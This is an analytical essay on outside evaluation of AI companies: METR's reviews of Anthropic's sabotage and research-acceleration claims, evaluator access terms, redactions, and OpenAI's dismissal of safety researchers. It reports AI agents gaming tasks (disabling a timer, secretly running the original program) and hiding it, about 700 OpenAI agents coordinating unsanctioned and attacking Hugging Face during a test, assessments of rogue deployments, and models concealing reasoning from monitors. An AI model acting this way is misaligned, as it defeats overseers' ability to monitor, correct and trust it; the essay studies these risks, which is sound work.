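Even a poor check would probably produce one success of this kind. To estimate the detection rate, an evaluator would also need to know about the dangerous models that passed, and might not learn of them until they cause harm. People outside OpenAI also cannot be sure that GPT-6.1 Astra would have done harm, since the company did not release it.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's policy commits it to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, but leaves it free to pause at other times. A company's conduct can thus be more or less cautious than its rules.

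Some insiders have been very critical of how AI companies handle safety. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches and then resigned. Robinson said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the problem lay more in their culture than in particular rules. This is one person's account and not conclusive, but Robinson knew both the published reports and the company. If he is right, OpenAI has the kind of decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

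Incident counts are a poor way to compare companies because they depend on how thoroughly each company searches for incidents. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and disclosed four breaches. A competitor that had the same faulty test environment but never searched its records would have none to report.

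## What outside reviewers of AI companies have found

Outside reviewers with access to an AI company's records can check claims that readers of its published documents have to take on trust. METR has carried out most of the reviews so far. It has usually examined whether a company has good grounds for calling its models safe enough, and has less often tested whether safeguards work.

### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

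In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot risk report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, poison its successors' training data or plant hidden weaknesses in code. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of sabotage because they were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning during them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

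METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines whether the evidence supported the argument in Anthropic's report. A small METR team worked on the review from 20 August to late October. The team read the unredacted report, a critique of it by Anthropic's own staff, and samples of test data. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions behind the argument. One was that METR knew about every unusual feature that could make the model more capable.

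METR agreed that the risk was low but still listed three significant and nine minor problems in the final version, down from six and seventeen in an earlier one. The main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Developers look for bad intentions partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. METR thought that training could teach a model to pursue a bad aim, or to recognise a test, without writing anything about it. The team considered this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4.

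Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may keep them but stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who saw only the finished argument would have had little reason to doubt the first answer.

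METR could not check everything Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, to find out whether their accounts matched those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency, which is weak evidence that there was none. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into the newer model.

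METR's review contains little evidence on how well Anthropic's safeguards work. METR considered running its own collection of misbehaving AI transcripts through Anthropic's monitors, but dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the behaviour in the collection differed too much from what the monitors were meant to detect. Anthropic did have results from tests in which auditors searched for faults that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR thought these results did little to show that auditors would catch a subtle fault, because the planted ones were common and easy to trigger. It recommended testing the monitors against planted misbehaviour or incidents that people had already identified.

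In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's reviewers, drawing partly on non-public material, concluded in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. They were judging Anthropic's reasoning and evidence, not whether the models were dangerous.

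METR later updated that review but kept the original available. It recommends the original because it covers the risk report as Anthropic first submitted it (METR, 2026). Keeping both matters because a company can improve its argument during a review, and someone who sees only the last version cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the reviewer.

### AI agents that run without permission

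In 2026 METR also began to make its own assessments of danger, instead of starting from a company's argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a group could survive the company's efforts to find it and shut it down.

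Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full chains of thought. Each also gave METR non-public information on what the models could do, how quickly the models were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which of their non-public information could appear in the public report.

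METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. Some of the evidence on motive came from models that cheated on tests. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes an agent that was told to make a program run faster and instead disabled the timer. Another had to recreate a program from scratch, and tried to run the original secretly in the background. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts. Such cheating shows that a model will break a rule to finish a task, but not necessarily that it would try to escape supervision. Some of the models also took steps to hide what they had done.

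METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months as the models improved, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR said only "plausibly" and gave no probability. The finding is also hard to apply to any one company, because METR avoided inviting comparisons between the four. It admits that its need for good relations with them affected some decisions, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The companies could also have withdrawn without public notice. All of this would tend to make the report milder, so its warning about small rogue deployments deserves more trust than the absence of warnings about other problems.

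According to METR's *Updates*, outside tests of the internal systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses at both companies in 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, two months after METR's warning, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI established on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

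METR then reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers. METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation as a partnership and notes that METR accepts no payment for such work.

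METR's staff reportedly spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, since one person reading 70,000 items in six eight-hour days would have about two and a half seconds for each.

An AI reader can miss things too, and people can check only a sample of its work. Suppose they reread 300 randomly chosen messages that the AI marked as unimportant and find none that are important. By the rule of three, the share of important messages among those it marked as unimportant is probably below 1 per cent. If the AI marked nearly all of the 70,000 messages as unimportant, there could still be up to 700 important ones that no person has read.

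The records may also be incomplete. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as other critical security systems. Conclusions about the agents' aims are less certain than the count of their messages, because investigators infer those aims largely from what the agents wrote. METR had argued in 2025 that a model might leave a bad aim out of its chain of thought.

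The investigation showed that the barriers around this test failed on a large scale. It could not show how many other attacks OpenAI's safeguards had stopped, or how often similar tests run without trouble.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR's longest review concerned a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which the company reaches when AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. If Anthropic underestimates the speed-up, these precautions may come too late.

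In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a less definite private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

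METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews. METR also studied test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers and internal surveys. Anthropic refused a few requests for data it considered too sensitive. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

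The main measurement used an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had gained points before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

METR estimated that the models' rate of improvement had increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An increase from 10 points a year to 19, for example, would be a factor of 1.9. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

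The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than those of other companies. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on the vaguer work that researchers do.

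Based on all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the reviewers simply found what they hoped to find.

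The threshold concerns the effect of AI, so METR also had to separate AI from other causes. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. A rough calculation then gives the effect of AI alone:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Replacing 1.9 with the ends of METR's interval gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4. By this calculation, the test scores cannot establish whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of 2, even if the 80 per cent guess is exactly right.

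### Why staff reported a much larger effect

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model gave a far higher figure in informal Slack polls. They estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, The Indian Express reports. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had estimated about half that.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff had answered with little effort, and one person's productivity is a different quantity from a company's rate of progress. Suppose AI makes half of the work needed for a new model 12 times faster, while the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. The whole then speeds up by:

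1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.8

An answer of 12 can therefore be honest and accurate even if METR's estimate of 1.9 for the company is right. It does not mean that Anthropic is moving 12 times faster. Employees may well be exaggerating, but the gap between the two figures does not show that they are.

### METR's estimate and Anthropic's own

Anthropic had published lower estimates in the weeks before METR's report. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the Claude Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 from the Haiku 5.5 system card.

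| Source of the estimate | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Below 2 | Effect of AI on the speed of research |
| Anthropic's private version of that report | Just below 2, possibly above | The same |
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | Speed-up |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 | Growth in test scores |
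| METR, November 2026 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in test scores, with newer unreleased models |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 | Growth in test scores |
| Anthropic's staff, informal polls | About 12 | Individual productivity |

According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 was higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's figure also lies within METR's interval. The difference therefore does not mean that either organisation made an error.

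The August report is harder to excuse because METR concluded that its public version "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning.

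Anthropic's public estimate fell just short of a threshold, much as Gujarat's auditors reported dust readings just under the legal limit. But the cases differ in that Anthropic recorded its doubts in the private version and gave that version to the outside reviewers. Readers of the public report learned that Anthropic was below the threshold, but not how close it thought it might be.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in a stock-market filing of 10 November. Anthropic based this view on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. In a system card dated the day before the filing, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, but it called that assessment uncertain.

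Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but an earlier version of the filing already contained a warning that Anthropic might "imminently" meet the threshold. A reviewer would have to settle whether the threshold applies to a model or to the company before determining when it was crossed.

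### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that the redactions had affected the supporting evidence, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

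Outsiders cannot easily make up for this by testing Anthropic's models themselves, because the acceleration is clearest when the newest internal models are included, and the public cannot use those. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might therefore have reached different conclusions if it had been published. For example, METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review, for reasons readers cannot see.

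Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster, which would increase the risks that concerned METR. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's analysis and its position on the threshold.

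McCandlish's safety argument is reasonable for withholding a description of a new training method, but weaker for withholding a fact that reveals how fast Anthropic is progressing without revealing how. Safety and competition are also reasons to remove much the same material, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic would have removed less if it had no competitors. Anthropic's redactions to its 2025 sabotage report were much smaller, and METR was able to tell the public that it considered them justified.

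### The chapter on chemical and biological weapons

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, reviewed the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) explains that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk in this area, but to no higher than "low".

The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters shows what reviewers can miss when they assess a written argument. Biology specialists can judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon and whether the company's estimate follows from its evidence, but they cannot learn from a risk report that a filter is switched off on a platform the report doesn't mention. A reviewer could have found the February report's reasoning sound while unfiltered conversations continued.

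### Which reviews tested a safeguard

The reviews differ in how much they reveal about whether a safety programme works:

| Review | What the reviewers did | Evidence on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, 2025 | Judged Anthropic's argument | Anthropic's own test results, which METR assessed |
| Automated research, February and August 2026 reports | Judged Anthropic's argument | Little, because the dispute was about the models' effect on research |
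| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Assessed the danger at four companies | Information from the companies and one outside test |
| Monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | Tested a safeguard directly | Weaknesses found at both companies |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Reconstructed one failure | Barriers that failed in a real attack |
| Speed of research at Anthropic, 2026 | Measured progress in capabilities | None |

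Only the monitoring tests were designed to challenge a safeguard, and they come closest to an effectiveness evaluation. Estimating how often the monitoring fails would also require knowing how many realistic attempts the testers made and how many the monitoring caught.

The November assessment was the most thorough of the reviews, but it measured the danger rather than the safety programme. If METR is right that progress has doubled, Anthropic has less time to prepare its precautions, but that doesn't show how well they work. None of the reviewers compared the harm that occurred under a company's safety programme with an estimate of what would have happened without it.

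## The terms on which outsiders examine AI companies

What an outside reviewer can discover, and how much of it the public learns, depends on the reviewer's agreement with the company. Until autumn 2026, AI companies mostly negotiated these agreements one review at a time. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic set out its scheme on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November. Both schemes are voluntary, and OpenAI's gives outsiders much less access than its chief executive had promised.

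### Terms of the earlier reviews

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims, add to the evidence for them and guard against blind spots. OpenAI kept some control over what became public. METR's summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, carried a note about the company's approval. Including such a note is honest, but readers still cannot tell whether OpenAI asked for changes.

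In its May 2026 report on four companies, METR thanked them for giving more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than evaluators had received in earlier engagements. The companies still decided what confidential information of theirs the public version could include.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much an evaluator can depend on a company's goodwill. METR worked on it with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI first planned for two days on site, which grew to six over three visits. The investigators noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had stopped after two days, they would have written their report from less complete records.

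OpenAI removed non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing the company's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But outsiders can be under pressure even without a contract clause. The investigators admitted worrying that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and said that this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction.

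Contracts can also restrict what evaluators publish. Reuters saw one that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The effect of such a clause depends on what counts as confidential. If the term covers everything the evaluator learns inside the company, the company can block publication of any of it.

### The dispute over who controls publication

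Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters anonymously that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

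Anthropic told Reuters that the anonymous account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. Its answer therefore confirms part of the account. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

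The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear has some basis, since METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its computer systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

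Both precautions would have drawbacks. An engineer is less likely to tell an evaluator about a failed safeguard while a colleague is listening. Few organisations have the skill to examine the most advanced AI systems, so a rule against evaluators working at two companies at once could leave some companies without a competent evaluator.

Evaluators issued minimum conditions in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The signatories ask for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. A company that dislikes a report can retaliate without suing, by giving the next review to someone else, as Vale reportedly did when an inspection firm refused to certify its dam. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators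 know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

On 14 October METR proposed more detailed terms. It asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, Reuters reports. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted nearly the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying the same question. This would include the company's training code and simulation tools, according to Mother Jones.

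Under METR's proposal on openness, a company could still refuse some requests, but readers would know about the refusals. Suppose an evaluator finds no sign of sabotage in the records of three teams and discloses that the company withheld those of a fourth. Readers can then decide how far the finding reassures them. Without the disclosure, they would probably assume that the finding covered all four teams.

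### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its scheme the day after METR made its proposals. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact parts of their reports, but they may challenge the redactions in public. Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights, and their access is close to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in this tier.

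Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute the redactions as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

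The categories include customer data, legally privileged information and, in the wording of CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, "certain model architecture details". Customer data will seldom matter to an assessment of sabotage, but architecture might, because a new design could let a model do more of its reasoning outside its chain of thought.

METR's November assessment of the speed of Anthropic's research is an uncertain guide to how the new scheme will work. That assessment began two months before the scheme's announcement, and Anthropic could redact anything non-public from it, including commercially sensitive details. Press reports of the October scheme do not list commercial sensitivity among the grounds for redaction. If Anthropic applies those grounds as narrowly as it has promised, METR's later reports should contain much more of the evidence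 behind their conclusions.

SecureBio, the non-profit that reviewed the biological and chemical chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review. Starting an unfamiliar evaluator on a small job is sensible, but it leaves SecureBio seeking better terms from the company whose work it is criticising. If Anthropic agrees, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether SecureBio was chosen for its competence or its tact.

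Anthropic has also chosen Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its models, attack their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic pays Faculty, and Accenture is one of Anthropic's business partners. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical. He may well be sincere, but a severe report could hurt Accenture's other dealings with Anthropic. Arthur Andersen faced the same kind of conflict when it audited Enron while selling it other services.

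METR has less to lose financially. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, although it acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. It could therefore survive a dispute with any one company, but it would lose access to that company's unreleased models, which nobody else can supply.

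Some security professionals doubt that six people are enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that such a team will spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, and that its findings will cover only what it had time to examine. He notes that large banks, which Anthropic uses as its comparison, get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is far more enthusiastic and hopes other developers will copy the scheme.

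Krell is right that METR cannot read everything, but it does not have to. The engineers in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the auditors' readings. A small team can learn a lot from a sample if it picks the sample itself and the company does not know the selection in advance. A bigger weakness in the comparison with banks is that bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, while METR can only advise and publish.

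### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length on his blog, TheZvi. He approves of the choice of organisations but not of the limits on what they may do.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. This breaks down into four claims:

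- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

If all six people work full time, Apollo will spend 24 person-months on these claims, compared with about six and a half for METR's assessment of Anthropic's research. But OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

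Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may not publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way.

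Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitor's logs. If it had no access to the logs and OpenAI declined to confirm the account, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistaken account. But if OpenAI controls the only other evidence, it can also keep an accurate account out of the report by staying silent.

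METR will look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and will see samples of saved model versions, training records and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope. METR published the results of an earlier three-week test of the monitoring on 22 October.

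Transluce, a non-profit research group, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's behaviour after its main training. It is not allowed to make public its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend to do about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results influence decisions to release a model. This would show whether bad results ever change what OpenAI does, which outsiders can rarely ask about any AI company.

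Goodfire studies the calculations inside a model to explain its behaviour. It will monitor training runs and help fix undesirable behaviour, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but its role is closer to a consultant's than to an independent evaluator's.

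Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, so OpenAI has not arranged a compliance review. Apollo and METR's work could be more informative than a compliance review, because they will search for dangerous behaviour that the company's safeguards failed to catch. But each looks at a limited set of records over a limited time, and OpenAI could break one of its own rules outside those limits without either noticing.

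The table compares both companies' arrangements by the conditions that make an evaluator reliable, with staff interviews separated from other access:

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Faculty at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves each team member |
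| Who pays | METR's own funders | Not stated | Anthropic | METR takes no fee; not stated for the others |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff | One chapter of a risk report | Still under discussion in October | Selected models, records and tools, different for each |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Not stated | Not stated | Mostly with staff OpenAI has approved |
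| Publication | No veto; redactions in defined categories | Needs Anthropic's approval | Still under discussion in October | After OpenAI redacts confidential information; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
| What follows a bad finding | Publicity, if METR publishes | Anthropic decides | Anthropic decides | Publicity, if the assessor may publish |

The companies differ most on access and interviews, where METR's position at Anthropic is clearly the strongest. Selection and consequences hardly differ, since each company chose its own evaluators and no outside body can make either company correct a problem an evaluator finds.

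### Altman's promise and the charge of retreat

After Amodei's announcement in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed the company to giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports the reaction of Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, to the terms OpenAI published. She said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

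If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that a truly independent investigation would not let the company choose interviewees or set different terms for each assessor.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that it will share what it learns. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

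Terms vary because there is no standard, but that does not explain why OpenAI left out what Altman had promised. METR had published a proposal a month earlier, and Anthropic had already given six outsiders roughly this kind of access. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October, says he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and says nobody had a good answer.

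Critics are right that the November terms fall short of the September promise. It is too early to know whether OpenAI has abandoned the promise or, as it suggests, begun with a cautious pilot. Its explanation will be much more credible if the plans for early 2027 go ahead, giving Transluce the wider access that both sides intend and METR a broader test of the monitoring.

The rule about unapproved employees may matter more than the missing Slack access. Suppose ten employees know that a safeguard failed, and each would independently tell an evaluator in private with a probability of 20 per cent. The chance that the evaluator hears of it is:

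1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Now suppose that having to involve the company reduces each person's willingness to 2 per cent:

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

The percentages are invented, but the evaluator needs only one person to speak, so even fairly reluctant staff are a good source if the conversation is private. An approved list of interviewees works only if it happens to include someone who knows about the problem and is willing to mention it.

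### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The company told the Wall Street Journal that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the first reports did not identify the information or the outside group that received it, or connect the dismissals to the investigation.

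Korbak gave his account on 8 October, as reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

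Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators.

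OpenAI's research leaders responded the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found clear policy violations and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said OpenAI remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

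Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the findings it relies on and the researchers say that nobody told them what they had done wrong. The two accounts may be partly compatible. OpenAI's rules on sensitive information could be so broad that staff break them in the course of ordinary work with an evaluator, in which case the researchers could have violated the rules by doing their jobs.

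Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees more careful around evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell an embedded assessor and guaranteeing that nobody who follows it will lose their job. The guarantee would be a small commitment and would not require the company to reopen the three cases.

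### What accords and laws require

Companies can change the terms of voluntary schemes, so government requirements matter. The United States federal government has mostly asked for promises. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord of September 2026, which includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

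The accord sets no rules for conducting these reviews, and CNBC notes that it left funding, access and reporting unsettled. A signatory could keep its pledge by paying a consultancy to check its files, or by letting an evaluator attack its safeguards without warning. The accord also lacks formal enforcement, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The roughly 400 scientists argued in an open letter of 13 October that voluntary commitments are not enough. They want an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with hacking skills and to keep a register of serious security incidents.

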